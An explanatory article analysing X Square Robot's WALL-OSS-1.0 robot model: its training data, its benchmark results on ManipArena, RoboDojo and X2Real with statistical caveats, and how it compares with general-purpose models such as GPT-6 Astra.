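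Roboticists were collecting corrections in situations that the model itself gets into before X Square existed, and one well-known version of the method is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Another Chinese group, the Qiyuan Research Institute, has tried to get a similar benefit without robots. In its SteerUMI system, a central computer works out where the model is weak while people are still recording, and augmented reality shows them what to record next. More than fifty handheld devices can work at once. 中金在线 reports that average task progress on five real tasks exceeded 90%, close to the result of DAgger on real robots. If that holds for other tasks, X Square could replace some of its takeovers with cheaper handheld recordings.

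ITBear reports that the takeover system has produced tens of thousands of hours of data. That could be around a tenth of the whole corpus, but the share depends on how the company counts hours. If an operator steps in for ten seconds during a two-minute attempt, counting the whole attempt gives twelve times as many hours as counting the correction alone.

ITBear describes no experiment in which X Square trained the model without the takeover data, so the size of the benefit is unknown. If the agent mistakes a failure for a success, nobody corrects the mistake, and the model keeps the weakness. The process also complicates zero-shot tests. It keeps adding training data on whatever the model recently failed at, so a task that was new to one version may not be new to the next.

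### Gen: learning from video without recorded movements

Even a UMI recording requires a special device. People have filmed far more manipulation with ordinary cameras worn on the head or chest, but those videos don't include measurements of the hand's position in three dimensions or its movement between frames. Without these measurements there are no action tokens to predict, so the ordinary training method can't use the videos to teach movement.

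One solution is to estimate the hand's position from the video and convert it into gripper movements. Liang Xiaodan, a professor at Sun Yat-sen University, told 雷峰网 that this hand tracking is the biggest obstacle to using video filmed from a bystander's viewpoint. If researchers overcame it, she said, they could use huge amounts of video from the internet.

According to ITBear, the Gen variant of WALL-OSS-1.0 adds "generative supervision", which lets it learn from first-person human video that lacks precise action labels. The term usually means that a network learns to produce part of its own input. Here, Gen would probably see the beginning of a video and predict what comes next, either as images or in a compressed form. The rest of the video would provide the correct answer, so nobody would have to measure the hand's movements.

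Suppose a video shows fingers closing around a cup. To predict the next frames well, the network has to learn that the cup will rise with the hand, that it will stay behind if the fingers haven't closed, and that coffee may spill if it tilts. A robot also needs this knowledge of how hands and objects interact.

Video alone can't teach a robot which commands to send to its motors, so Gen also needs UMI and robot recordings. It also has to connect what it learns from five-fingered hands with the movements of a two-fingered gripper. The network could also use much of its capacity to predict details a robot doesn't need, such as shadows or the pattern on a tablecloth.

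X Square Robot also lists first-person human video, internet video and UMI-style recordings among the training data for WALL-WM, a model earlier than Gen that predicts physical events. ITBear reports no test scores for Gen. To measure what the video adds, X Square could train Gen with and without it, keeping the robot and UMI recordings the same, and compare the two versions on tasks involving objects that appear only in the video.

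## How well it performs in tests

X Square Robot supports its claims about WALL-OSS-1.0 mainly with three tests, two with real robots and one in a simulator. The tests use different tasks and scoring rules, so their percentages cannot be compared.

| | Open-ended test | ManipArena | RoboDojo simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | X Square | Three universities and X Square | Academic researchers |
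| Robot | Real | Real | Simulated, with two arms |
| Tasks | 312, chosen by evaluators | 15 fixed tabletop tasks | 42 fixed tasks |
| Version tested | WALL-OSS-1.0 | WALL-OSS-1.0 | WALL-OSS-1.0-Lite |
| Training on the test tasks | None, according to X Square | None, according to X Square | Usual for entrants, on 34 of the tasks |
| Main result | 55.1% success | 1,101 of 1,500 points | Score of 42.59 |

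When ITBear covered the release, nobody outside the company had reproduced either of the real-robot results.

### The open-ended test

ITBear reports that evaluators in this test could ask the robot for whatever they liked, whereas most robot tests use a fixed list of tasks, which developers can prepare for. The evaluators ran 377 trials. X Square averaged the results of trials that used the same instruction, which left 312 tasks. It sorted these into 47 clusters of similar tasks, covering nine kinds of ability.

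The averaging prevents a popular request from counting more than once. If two evaluators asked the robot to put a cup on a shelf and it succeeded once, the task would count as half a success. But there were only 65 more trials than tasks, so at least 247 of the 312 tasks were tried only once. The test therefore covers many different requests but gives little information about how reliably the robot can repeat any one of them.

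The model succeeded in 55.1% of attempts and averaged 6.45 points out of 10. If each complete success earned all 10 points, successes contributed 5.51 points to that average and failures contributed the remaining 0.94, or about 2.1 points per failed attempt. When the robot failed, it therefore tended to fail early, for example by reaching for the cup and missing it.

ITBear reports success rates of 66.5% for multi-step tasks, 62.2% for picking up and placing objects, and 57.7% for tasks that need both arms. All three are above the overall rate, so the model must have done worse on other tasks. If half the tasks were in categories that averaged 62%, for instance, the other half would have averaged 48%. ITBear doesn't name the weaker categories, but the most likely are cloth and precise insertion, since WALL-OSS-0.5 did worst with those.

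Oddly, the robot did better on multi-step tasks than on single placements. If it can pick up and place one object 62.2% of the time, it should manage two in a row only about 39% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. The evaluators may have chosen easy steps, such as opening a drawer that was already ajar, or the robot may have had time to retry. The category may also have contained few tasks. With 60, for example, chance alone could move the rate by 12 percentage points in either direction.

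For the whole test, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. With p = 0.551 and n = 312, the margin is about ±5.5 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 50% to 61%.

This assumes that the tasks are independent, which they probably aren't. A robot that can grasp a mug can probably grasp a glass, so results within a cluster are likely to be similar. If all the tasks in each cluster succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 47 independent results and the margin would be about ±14 points. The true margin is somewhere between the two.

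### Were the tasks new to the model?

中金在线 describes the 312 tasks as never seen before. ITBear calls the result "zero-shot", which can be a weaker claim, because X Square used that term in May for tasks in WALL-OSS-0.5's training data.

X Square's earlier definition of an unseen task left room for overlap with the training data. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* counted a task as unseen if X Square had not collected data for the identical task on the robot used in the test and the props were in new combinations. If the company used this definition again, a task could count as unseen even though someone had recorded it many times with a handheld gripper. This loophole matters much more than it did in May because such recordings are the largest source of training data for WALL-OSS-1.0.

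Even when evaluators chose the tasks, many of their ideas probably had close matches in the hundreds of thousands of hours of training recordings. Someone asked to invent a job for a robot is likely to think of clearing a table or putting away a cup, and someone recording everyday tasks in a kitchen is likely to think of the same things.

X Square could measure the overlap by searching the labels on its recordings for each of the 312 instructions. It could then report the success rate separately for tasks with and without a close match. None of the accounts of the release mentions such a search.

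The evaluators' experience could also have affected the result. ITBear doesn't say whether they worked for X Square or had used the robot before. People who had watched it struggle with towels might have stopped asking it to fold them, without meaning to make the test easier.

The test suggests that WALL-OSS-1.0 can carry out about half of a varied set of requests without preparation, which is useful to customers even if the training data contained similar tasks. The test is weaker evidence for the company's larger claim that the model can apply what it has learned to unfamiliar tasks. ITBear gives no score for any other model on these requests, so readers cannot tell how hard they were.

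### ManipArena: half the trials, three-quarters of the points

ManipArena is a fixed set of tasks for real robots. X Square helped to create it, although ITBear's release-day article calls it a third-party benchmark. The paper *ManipArena* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists the company among its authors' affiliations, alongside Sun Yat-sen University, Tsinghua University and MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. Two of the authors, Qian Wang and Hao Wang, share their names with X Square's chief executive and chief technology officer.

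The company had a say in which abilities the benchmark would test, and ITBear notes that the company also supplied the scores. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the universities' involvement may have made the rules fairer. But ITBear doesn't say who operated the robot and judged the trials, or whether the judges knew which model they were watching.

WALL-OSS-1.0 attempted 15 tabletop tasks ten times each, using its pretrained weights. Each trial was worth up to 10 points, for a maximum of 1,500. The model scored 1,101 points (73.4%) but completed only 50.67% of the trials.

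The difference comes from partial credit. The robot fully succeeded in 76 of 150 trials (50.67%), which earned 760 points. The other 341 points came from the 74 failed trials, an average of 4.6 each, so in a typical failure the robot probably got about halfway, as when it grips a charger's plug but misses the socket.

The 50.67% is more relevant to someone who needs the charger plugged in, but the points are better for comparing models because they distinguish a robot that nearly finishes from one that never touches the plug.

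The model succeeded in 78% of trials on semantic tasks, where the robot has to recognise something about the objects before it can move them correctly. It completed every trial of sorting earphones, matching objects and picking out fruit. ITBear doesn't give the number of semantic tasks, but five would fit well, since 78% of 50 trials is exactly 39. The other ten tasks would then have 37 successes in 100 trials.

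If so, WALL-OSS-1.0 was about twice as likely to succeed when the main difficulty was choosing the right object as when the main difficulty was handling it. By the same calculation, the semantic results were uneven. The robot succeeded in all 30 trials on three of the tasks, but in only 9 of the 20 trials on the other two. X Square's training method is meant to keep the backbone's knowledge of pictures and text available for movement, and the perfect scores are good evidence that this works at least some of the time.

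The margin of error for 150 trials is about ±8 percentage points, again assuming the trials are independent. This is a reasonable guide to how the same robot would perform if it attempted the same 15 tasks again. It is a much weaker guide to tabletop work in general, because 15 tasks are a small sample however often the robot repeats them. If success rates on individual tasks typically differed from the average by 35 points, the margin for tabletop tasks in general would be close to ±20 points.

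### How large is the lead over π0.5?

X Square says that WALL-OSS-1.0 scored 70.8% higher, in relative terms, than a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on several tasks. Dividing WALL-OSS-1.0's 1,101 points by 1.708 gives about 645 points for π0.5, or 43.0% of the maximum, so WALL-OSS-1.0 leads by about 30 percentage points.

The π0.5 result is probably the one that X Square published in May. In the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*, a fine-tuned π0.5 also averaged 43.0% on 15 real-robot tasks. Both sets had ten trials per task and included matching objects. The May set had five reasoning tasks, which is also the number that fits the semantic results in November. The simplest explanation is that X Square ran WALL-OSS-1.0 on the same tasks and compared it with the existing scores, though the similarities could be a coincidence.

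If that is right, the May report partly answers ITBear's question about how well X Square had fine-tuned π0.5. π0.5 had the same 500 or so demonstrations per task as WALL-OSS-0.5. It also did equally well on the reasoning tasks, which would be unlikely if the fine-tuning had gone badly wrong. A lack of data probably didn't hold π0.5 back, but different training settings might still have raised its score.

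The lead is too large to be due to chance, since even under cautious assumptions the margin of error for the difference between two models with 150 trials each is about ±11 percentage points. If the pretraining data really contained no demonstrations of these tasks, a model with no fine-tuning on them clearly beat one trained on hundreds of demonstrations of each.

That condition is the main weakness of the comparison. If the tasks are the same, X Square already had around 7,500 demonstrations of them in May, six months before it released WALL-OSS-1.0. The new model's training data include teleoperated recordings, and none of the accounts of the release says whether the company left these demonstrations out. They would be a tiny part of a corpus of millions of recordings, but they would cover exactly the tasks on which X Square later tested the model. ManipArena would then be a useful measure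 of how well the model retained those tasks from training, but not of its zero-shot performance.

WALL-OSS-1.0 would have a similar advantage if X Square tested it on the same kind of arm it used to collect training data, because the model would already have been trained on that arm's movements. ITBear doesn't identify the robot, so the result can't support the claim that the model works with unfamiliar robot bodies.

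### How large is the lead over WALL-OSS-0.5?

X Square reports a 52.5% improvement over WALL-OSS-0.5, which implies that the older model scored about 722 points, or 48.1% of the maximum. This can't be its fine-tuned result from May, which was 60.5% and would equal about 908 points. The company probably ran WALL-OSS-0.5 without fine-tuning, which gave a similar average of 51.1% on a different set of tasks.

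| Model | Points out of 1,500 | Share of maximum | Fine-tuned on the tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS-1.0 | 1,101 | 73.4% | No |
| WALL-OSS-0.5, May result | about 908 | 60.5% | Yes |
| WALL-OSS-0.5, November comparison | about 722 | 48.1% | Probably not |
| π0.5 | about 645 | 43.0% | Yes |

The May result for WALL-OSS-0.5 belongs in this table only if the two sets of tasks are the same.

On this reading, X Square compared WALL-OSS-1.0 with a fine-tuned π0.5 but an untuned WALL-OSS-0.5. Comparing two untuned models is a fair way to measure progress in pretraining. But a customer who could fine-tune the older model would want to know how it performed after fine-tuning, and WALL-OSS-1.0's lead over that version is about 21%, down from 52.5%.

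It would still be impressive for the new model to beat its fine-tuned predecessor without any fine-tuning. Most of the gain seems to come from the semantic tasks, which make up a third of the total. If failed semantic trials earned 4.6 points each, the average for a failed trial, WALL-OSS-1.0 earned about 441 of 500 points on semantic tasks and 660 of 1,000 on manipulation tasks, compared with about 297 and 611 for the fine-tuned WALL-OSS-0.5. Semantic tasks would then account for roughly three-quarters of the improvement. On manipulation tasks, pretraining on far more data would have done slightly better than fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations per task.

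The estimate of 722 points also makes π0.5 look like a weak baseline, because it would mean that WALL-OSS-0.5 had already outscored the fine-tuned π0.5 without being fine-tuned itself. Either X Square's pretraining was already very effective in May, or these tasks suit its models especially well. The second explanation is more likely for ring stacking, which was in WALL-OSS-0.5's pretraining data.

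### RoboDojo: a more independent test, in simulation

RoboDojo is the only one of the three tests that X Square had no part in designing. The test's paper, *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is by researchers from the University of Hong Kong, Tsinghua University, Peking University, the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities. A non-profit foundation, AI MMLab Club, maintains the leaderboard, and the rules bar companies from funding or running the official evaluation.

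The simulated robot has two arms and attempts 42 tasks in five categories:

- **Generalization (12 tasks).** In half the attempts, the simulator changes the background, lighting and objects and adds clutter, with up to 25 extra items on the table.
- **Memory (6 tasks).** The robot has to use something it saw earlier, for example by remembering an object that has disappeared along a conveyor belt and picking a matching one later.
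- **Precision (8 tasks).** Small errors cause failure, as in inserting tubes into narrow holes.
- **Long-horizon (8 tasks).** The robot has to complete a series of steps, such as sorting several objects into different places.
- **Open (8 tasks).** The instructions are new, but the necessary skills appear in the training data in other contexts.

The robot attempts each task 50 times. As in ManipArena, the results include both a success rate and a score with partial credit. The overall result is the average of the five category results, so each memory task counts twice as much as each generalization task.

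WALL-OSS-1.0-Lite scored 42.59 points, which is not a success rate. According to ITBear, this was the highest score on 5 November among models working without an agent system, a separate AI program that helps direct the robot. Lite was 3.33 points ahead of the runner-up and also led in generalization and memory.

The lead in memory is a change from WALL-OSS-0.5, which had none, and training on earlier observations may explain it. The lead in generalization is encouraging because most earlier models had done badly when the scene changed. In the July results, the overall leader scored 21.98 on those tasks in the standard scene but 1.57 in changed ones, and π0.5 scored 20.92 and 5.82.

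RoboDojo's organisers supply 100 demonstrations for each of 34 tasks, about 20 hours of data in all, and entrants normally train on them. The benchmark therefore doesn't primarily measure zero-shot ability, which X Square emphasised at the release. If X Square trained on the demonstrations, the result mostly shows how well Lite learns from a modest number of examples, which is useful to anyone planning to fine-tune the model.

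The eight Open tasks come closest to a zero-shot test because the organisers supply no demonstrations of them. In July, the best model scored 1.98 on these tasks, while human experts controlling the simulated robot scored 85.13. ITBear gives no Open score for Lite. Of the unpublished RoboDojo numbers, that one would best show whether the model can carry out new instructions.

### Who leads RoboDojo now?

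The top of the leaderboard changes quickly. A system from Simate led at the end of September (Gasgoo, *GenRobot Helps Simate Top the RoboDojo Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Leaderboard*, 2026). By 9 October, VPP2, a model from the Chinese company 星动纪元, had taken the lead with a score of 39.26 and a success rate of 32.26% (高, *星动纪元VPP2获RoboDojo榜首*, 2026). VPP2's score is exactly 3.33 points below Lite's, so VPP2 was almost certainly the runner-up on 5 November.

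Lite appears to have lost first place since then. On 1 December, 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reported that Manifold AI's WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview was first on the main simulation leaderboard. That model also worked without an agent system.

| Date in 2026 | Leading model | Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 13.07 | 8.80% |
| 9 October | VPP2 | 39.26 | 32.26% |
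| 5 November | WALL-OSS-1.0-Lite | 42.59 | Not reported |
| 1 December | WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview | Not reported | 36.05% |

The last two rows are hard to compare because Lite has only a score and WorldScape has only a success rate. If Lite's ratio of success rate to score were the same as VPP2's, its success rate would be about 35%, just below WorldScape's 36.05%. Lite could still have the higher score even if WorldScape completes more tasks.

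The rules for verified results may also affect the ranking. Under the July rules, a result is verified only if the entrant releases the tested weights and its code, and the model passes a check on hidden arrangements of the objects. The leaderboard lists other results separately. X Square had not made the weights of WALL-OSS-1.0 available for download when it announced its result, so Lite would not have qualified unless the organisers had changed the rules.

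Lite's 3.33-point lead over VPP2 is unlikely to be entirely due to chance. For one full run of 2,100 attempts, the margin of error is at most about ±2.2 points for each model's score and ±3.1 for the difference between two models, slightly less than Lite's lead. But training the same model again can also change its score, which is why the rules require three separately trained versions. ITBear doesn't report how much Lite's score varied.

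Lite's small lead is also weak evidence that X Square's huge training corpus helps. According to 高, VPP2 used only the standard dataset. If that means it had no other robot recordings, VPP2 trained on about 20 hours of them and came within 3.33 points of Lite, whose model family was trained on hundreds of thousands of hours. Broad training may not improve RoboDojo scores much, since RoboDojo supplies demonstrations for most of its tasks.

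Agent systems, which have a separate board, can score higher still. A different WorldScape system reached 46.58 on that board in October, according to 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆*, so Lite's 42.59 was not the best result on RoboDojo even on 5 November. Separating the two kinds of system is reasonable because an agent can help with planning and correcting mistakes, which makes it harder to tell what the robot model can do by itself.

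All of these systems still score well below people. The human experts in July scored 80.42 and completed 76.03% of their attempts, so Lite reached a little over half their score. But the best score without an agent had more than tripled in four months, and the gap may close soon.

### Does success in simulation carry over to real robots?

RoboDojo's own results suggest that a high rank in its simulation is not a reliable sign of a high rank on real robots. Chen and colleagues also tested ten models on 18 real-world tasks, using three kinds of two-armed robot. InternVLA-A1 ranked 17th of 30 in simulation but second of ten on the real robots. The tasks were different, so the two rankings would not match perfectly even if the simulator were flawless.

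π0.5 came first on the real robots, with a score of 22.9 and a success rate of 12.8%, while experienced people controlling the same robots completed every task. Its score was 32.0 on one robot and 9.1 on another. Each robot had its own six tasks, so the difference is not due to the robot alone, but it shows how much a model's results depend on the choice of test. Compared with these scores, the 43.0% that π0.5 apparently earned in X Square's tests suggests that the company's 15 tasks were easier or suited the model better.

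The real-robot part of RoboDojo would be a good next test for WALL-OSS-1.0. Three evaluators score every recording without knowing which model they are watching, and the organisers publish the videos. Entrants can connect their models remotely without handing over the weights, at least for private testing. X Square could run the model with and without the 100 demonstrations the organisers supply for each task. This would show how much WALL-OSS-1.0 can do without preparation, on robots and tasks the company did not choose.

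## General-purpose AI models as rivals and as planners

X Square Robot released WALL-OSS-1.0 during a dispute about whether robots need their own foundation models. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed it was disbanding its separate robotics team because it expects general-purpose models built for language, code and images to control robots as well. If OpenAI is right, a factory could use the same model for its robots as for its office work, and X Square would have to compete with much larger companies.

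A general-purpose model usually controls a robot by writing code. To pick up a cup, it might estimate the cup's position from a camera image, write a short program that lowers the gripper and closes it, run the program and look at the result. A VLA predicts the movements directly.

OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, largely for its skill at using computers. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee then connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. After five rounds, the painting was surprisingly good.

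### OpenAI's decision

OpenAI confirmed the change on 13 November. According to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), the robotics researchers joined the company's main research team, while the applied robotics and hardware staff moved to its Applied organisation. At the start of the year, OpenAI's researchers had expected to build on video generators such as Sora, which need some implicit understanding of the physical world to produce realistic video. The company said it changed course because GPT-6 Astra and other general models could be used directly on robots. It expects the merger to speed up its robotics work and still aims to show a humanoid robot in 2027.

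Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". Money may also have been a factor. OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told staff to give up "side quests".

凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) reports that about 100 people were working in shifts at OpenAI's San Francisco laboratory early in 2026 to collect robot data, so the decision doesn't mean that OpenAI thinks such data is unnecessary. If OpenAI trains its general models on that data, those models will be partly robot models too.

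Google DeepMind develops general-purpose models but still makes separate models for robots. It announced the latest one in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November 2026.

### The case for a separate robot model

X Square's chief executive, Wang Qian, thinks general models are unlikely to overwhelm robotics companies for now. ITBear reports three reasons: someone has to collect data from the physical world, adapt the model to the hardware and keep the robot running reliably.

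Wang Hao, the chief technology officer, argued similarly at a panel on 29 November that AI companies expect to win quickly by buying some data and betting everything on one attempt, but that nobody can solve a concrete problem without real-world data, according to 雷峰网. Gan Ruyi, who leads X Square's work on algorithms, accepts that GPT-6 Astra is good at planning but says it does poorly at jobs that depend on touch and fine control of force, such as threading a needle.

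Others expect the advantage of specialised models to be brief. Several founders of robotics companies said at the Bund conference in Shanghai that it might last only one or two years, according to ITBear. Wang Yudi, an investment director at Meituan, which is one of X Square's main investors, told the November panel that general models had already closed part of the gap he had based his investments on. He had been worried about robotics companies but is now cautiously optimistic, because better general models also make robots more useful.

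The argument about data supports training on robot recordings, but it doesn't show that a robotics company has to do the training. Liang Xiaodan, the Sun Yat-sen University professor, told the same panel that AI companies such as OpenAI already buy more robot data than robotics companies do. She expects the AI companies to end up with the general abilities, and robotics companies to make small on-robot models and the software that coordinates them.

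General models already appear to be receiving special training for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compared 21 language models' robot results with their coding skill. Models that were better at coding mostly did better with robots too, but GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, did far better with robots than its coding scores predicted. Playground believes developers have fine-tuned the newest models for robots, although it can't confirm this from public results.

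Gan's point about touch also applies to X Square. The handheld-gripper recordings the company has described contain no force measurements, so WALL-OSS-1.0 probably didn't learn much about touch, though it may be better at fine work for other reasons, such as its speed.

### What X2Real measures

X Square's most direct evidence against general models comes from X2Real, a simulation benchmark it built itself. The total scores, as ITBear reports them, were:

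| Model | Kind of model | X2Real score |
|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS-1.0 | VLA | 67.55 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | 53.74 |
| Lingbot-VLA-2.0, from Ant Group's robotics company | VLA | 40.94 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 37.75 |

The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes 44 tasks in ten groups. Some mainly test whether a model can work out what to do, for example by remembering an earlier event or finding the right row and column. Others test whether it can carry out movements that involve tools, moving objects or two arms. In one of three especially hard tasks, the robot must solve a five-layer Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 31 moves.

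Each task consists of subtasks, and software checks each one using information about the simulated objects that the model doesn't receive. Putting fruit in a microwave, for example, has five subtasks. X2Real reports task progress and success rates. ITBear doesn't explain how X Square calculated the total scores, so 67.55 may not be a success rate.

The benchmark supplies demonstrations for fine-tuning, all recorded against a simulated green screen, and then tests the models with other backgrounds, lighting and objects. In the September report, the best of four fine-tuned models succeeded 53.9% of the time in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. In the November comparison, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, beat π0.5 by 16 points. ITBear doesn't say which models were trained on the demonstrations, so π0.5 may have had training on these tasks that GPT-6 Astra lacked.

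X Square adjusted the simulator until its virtual arms moved to within millimetres of real ones given the same commands. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.84 in the September report. By the public release in October, it had risen to 0.96 for success rates and 0.99 for progress, according to 高 (2026), in *自变量发布 X2Real 仿真评测基准*. Simulated results account for about 71% of the variation in real ones at a correlation of 0.84, and 92% at 0.96. This is good evidence that X2Real predicts how VLAs perform on X Square's own robots, though it may be less accurate for a language model that takes a long time to reason.

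Wang Hao himself criticized simulation rankings on the grounds that a model in a simulator can stop for ten seconds before acting, or go back and try something else after a mistake. If X2Real paused while GPT-6 Astra produced its answers, GPT-6 Astra would do worse on a real robot, and WALL-OSS-1.0's true lead would be larger than 14 points.

### How a language model connects to the robot

X2Real connects very different models to the same simulated robot through an interface called Policy Space. Policy Space puts the camera images and joint readings into a common format, which an adapter then converts into the input each model accepts. Policy Space then turns the model's output into robot commands.

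The adapter for GPT-6 Astra would have to present the robot's situation as images and text and convert the model's reply into movement. ITBear doesn't report how X Square did this. The model might have written gripper positions as numbers, chosen from ready-made commands such as "move to this point", or written whole programs.

Whether a general-purpose model works as a coding agent or generates actions directly could account for much of WALL-OSS-1.0's lead. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) reports that in Nvidia's simulated RoboLab-120 test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time as a coding agent but 66.3% when it generated actions directly. Both results were higher than the 51% that specialised robot models reached.

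In RoboColiseum, another simulation test, a general model performed worse when it received less information. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that removing feedback about errors in the robot's movements lowered success at following instructions from 90% to 80% and raised the average time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved all four block-placing problems with a record of earlier steps, but only two without one. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement.

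X Square also compared its new model with GPT-6 Astra, an older version of Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra came out six days before WALL-OSS-1.0 and is 317 points above GPT-6 Astra in Playground's ranking, which corresponds to odds of about six to one that it outscores the older version. GPT-6.2 Astra might well beat WALL-OSS-1.0 on X2Real.

### Other tests of general models

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, during which it could write notes and code. It then had ten scored attempts, each in a room with a different layout and details, and kept only its notes and code from practice.

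GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting parts onto carts from a conveyor. But the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The models prepared with five practice attempts, so this was not a zero-shot test, but they were still far easier to adapt than a model that needs hundreds of demonstrations.

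The gap between reasoning and handling also appears in RoboColiseum. Four general models did better than specialised ones at following instructions and judging where things were, but all four did worse than the specialised model Paimon on tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one attempt, a general model recognised a pot but held it awkwardly. After a hint to grasp the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

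General models are also getting better at handling objects. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports results from Ember-0, a test with real two-armed robots in which each model attempts 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time. The newer model also tied a knot, and it spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Cloth was among the weakest areas for WALL-OSS-0.5, so X Square can't assume specialised models will keep an advantage there.

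These accounts show that general models can beat many robot models, but none includes a score for WALL-OSS-1.0, so they don't show whether general models can beat it. The same is true of Playground's overall ranking, in which language models hold the first two places.

### Speed, cost and reliability

On RoboDojo's hardest real-robot tasks, the best general model succeeds in about one attempt in ten. Playground estimates that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model fees. Most of that time and money goes to failed attempts, since each attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50.

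Playground calculates that if progress continued at its pace since September, the best system would finish 90% of these tasks within a year, at about $12 per task. This is a bold projection from three months of data, and two models released eight days apart account for much of the gain in that period. At the slower pace of the past two years, the best system would finish about a quarter of the tasks by then.

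Delay is a harder problem than cost for some jobs. In RoboColiseum, the complete system made an average of 16.7 planning decisions in 32.5 minutes, or about one every two minutes, including the time the robot spent moving. WALL-OSS-1.0 can predict new movements in less than 60 milliseconds. If someone nudges a cup while the gripper is closing, a program written two minutes earlier may miss the cup unless it tracks the cup's position.

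*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, attributes the delay to slow reasoning and internet connections. It adds that language models may be less reliable than established robot systems, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous. The essay predicts that developers will overcome both limits. They could train a small, fast model to imitate a large one, but Gan argues that the large model would still have to produce data on the tasks in question.

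### A general model plans and WALL-OSS-1.0 acts

A robot can also use both kinds of model. ITBear gives the example of "clear the table", where a general AI agent works out the subtasks and passes them to WALL-OSS-1.0, which produces the movements for each. The agent needs to respond only when a subtask ends or fails, so a delay of several seconds matters much less than it would during a grasp. The agent can also vary the detail of its instructions, since WALL-OSS-1.0's training labels cover four levels of detail.

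Experiments by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, support this arrangement. Its models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but they completed real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that the newest models need less help, although they still have trouble with the kind of handling WALL-OSS-1.0 is meant for.

Other Chinese groups have built similar systems. 机器之心's *具身智能或进入token时代，清华团队提出Harness VLA引领范式变迁* (2026) describes a Tsinghua University system that adds an agent to a VLA without changing the VLA's weights. RoboHarness, the subject of 雷峰网's *Agent 走向具身世界*, coordinates several types of robot models during long tasks.

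A harness is the software around an AI model that lets it do practical work. *什么是 Agent Harness* (杨, 2026) lists its usual parts as a loop that keeps the model working, access to tools, memory, limits on what the model may do, and logs. X Square's version, XR Harness, is available as a preview on GitHub. ITBear calls it a framework for evaluating agents, which presumably means it runs an agent on robot tasks and records the results.

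### One request, with a failed grasp

Suppose a table has a mug and some waste paper on it, and someone asks the robot to clear it. ITBear doesn't describe XR Harness's individual steps, but a harness of this kind could handle the request as follows:

1. The harness sends the agent the request, the camera images and a list of available tools. One of the tools runs WALL-OSS-1.0 with a written instruction.
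2. The agent plans four subtasks: pick up the mug, put it on the tray, pick up the paper and put it in the bin.
3. It calls WALL-OSS-1.0 with "pick up the mug". The robot model predicts one action chunk after another while the arm moves.
4. The gripper closes too early and pushes the mug aside. WALL-OSS-1.0 may correct this itself, since the next images show the mug's new position. If it keeps missing, the harness stops the attempt after a time limit.
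5. The agent examines the new images, finds the mug still on the table and records the failure. It tries a more precise instruction, "grasp the mug by the handle".
6. This time the robot lifts the mug. The agent checks the images again and moves on to the tray.
7. If the grasp had failed repeatedly, the agent could have left the mug and dealt with the paper, or asked a person for help, as X Square's data-collection agent does.

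RoboColiseum suggests why steps 5 and 6 might work. A hint about where to hold the pot was enough to fix the grasp, and a record of earlier attempts helped the model avoid repeating a mistake.

Retries could make long jobs much more likely to succeed. WALL-OSS-1.0 completed 62.2% of pick-and-place tasks in X Square's open-ended test. At that rate, it would complete a job of five such tasks in a row only 9% of the time (0.622⁵). One retry per task would raise the success rate to 85.7% for each task (1 − 0.378²) and 46% for the whole job. Two retries per task would raise the success rate for the whole job to 76%.

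This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every attempt is independent and that the agent notices every failure. If the agent missed one failure in five, a single retry would raise the success rate for the whole job to only about 35%. The agent also can't retry after the robot breaks the mug. Better planning won't help much with a movement that WALL-OSS-1.0 has never learned.

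## Versions, access and use in parcel sorting

A developer who wants an agent to direct WALL-OSS-1.0 has to call it through WALL-API-1.0, which offers the model family, according to 爱范儿.

The family includes two smaller models, Lite (4 billion parameters) and Nano (2 billion), meant for cheap fine-tuning and efficient deployment. ITBear doesn't give sizes for the full model or for the AR and Gen versions. AR produces movement as tokens, and Gen also learns from ordinary video.

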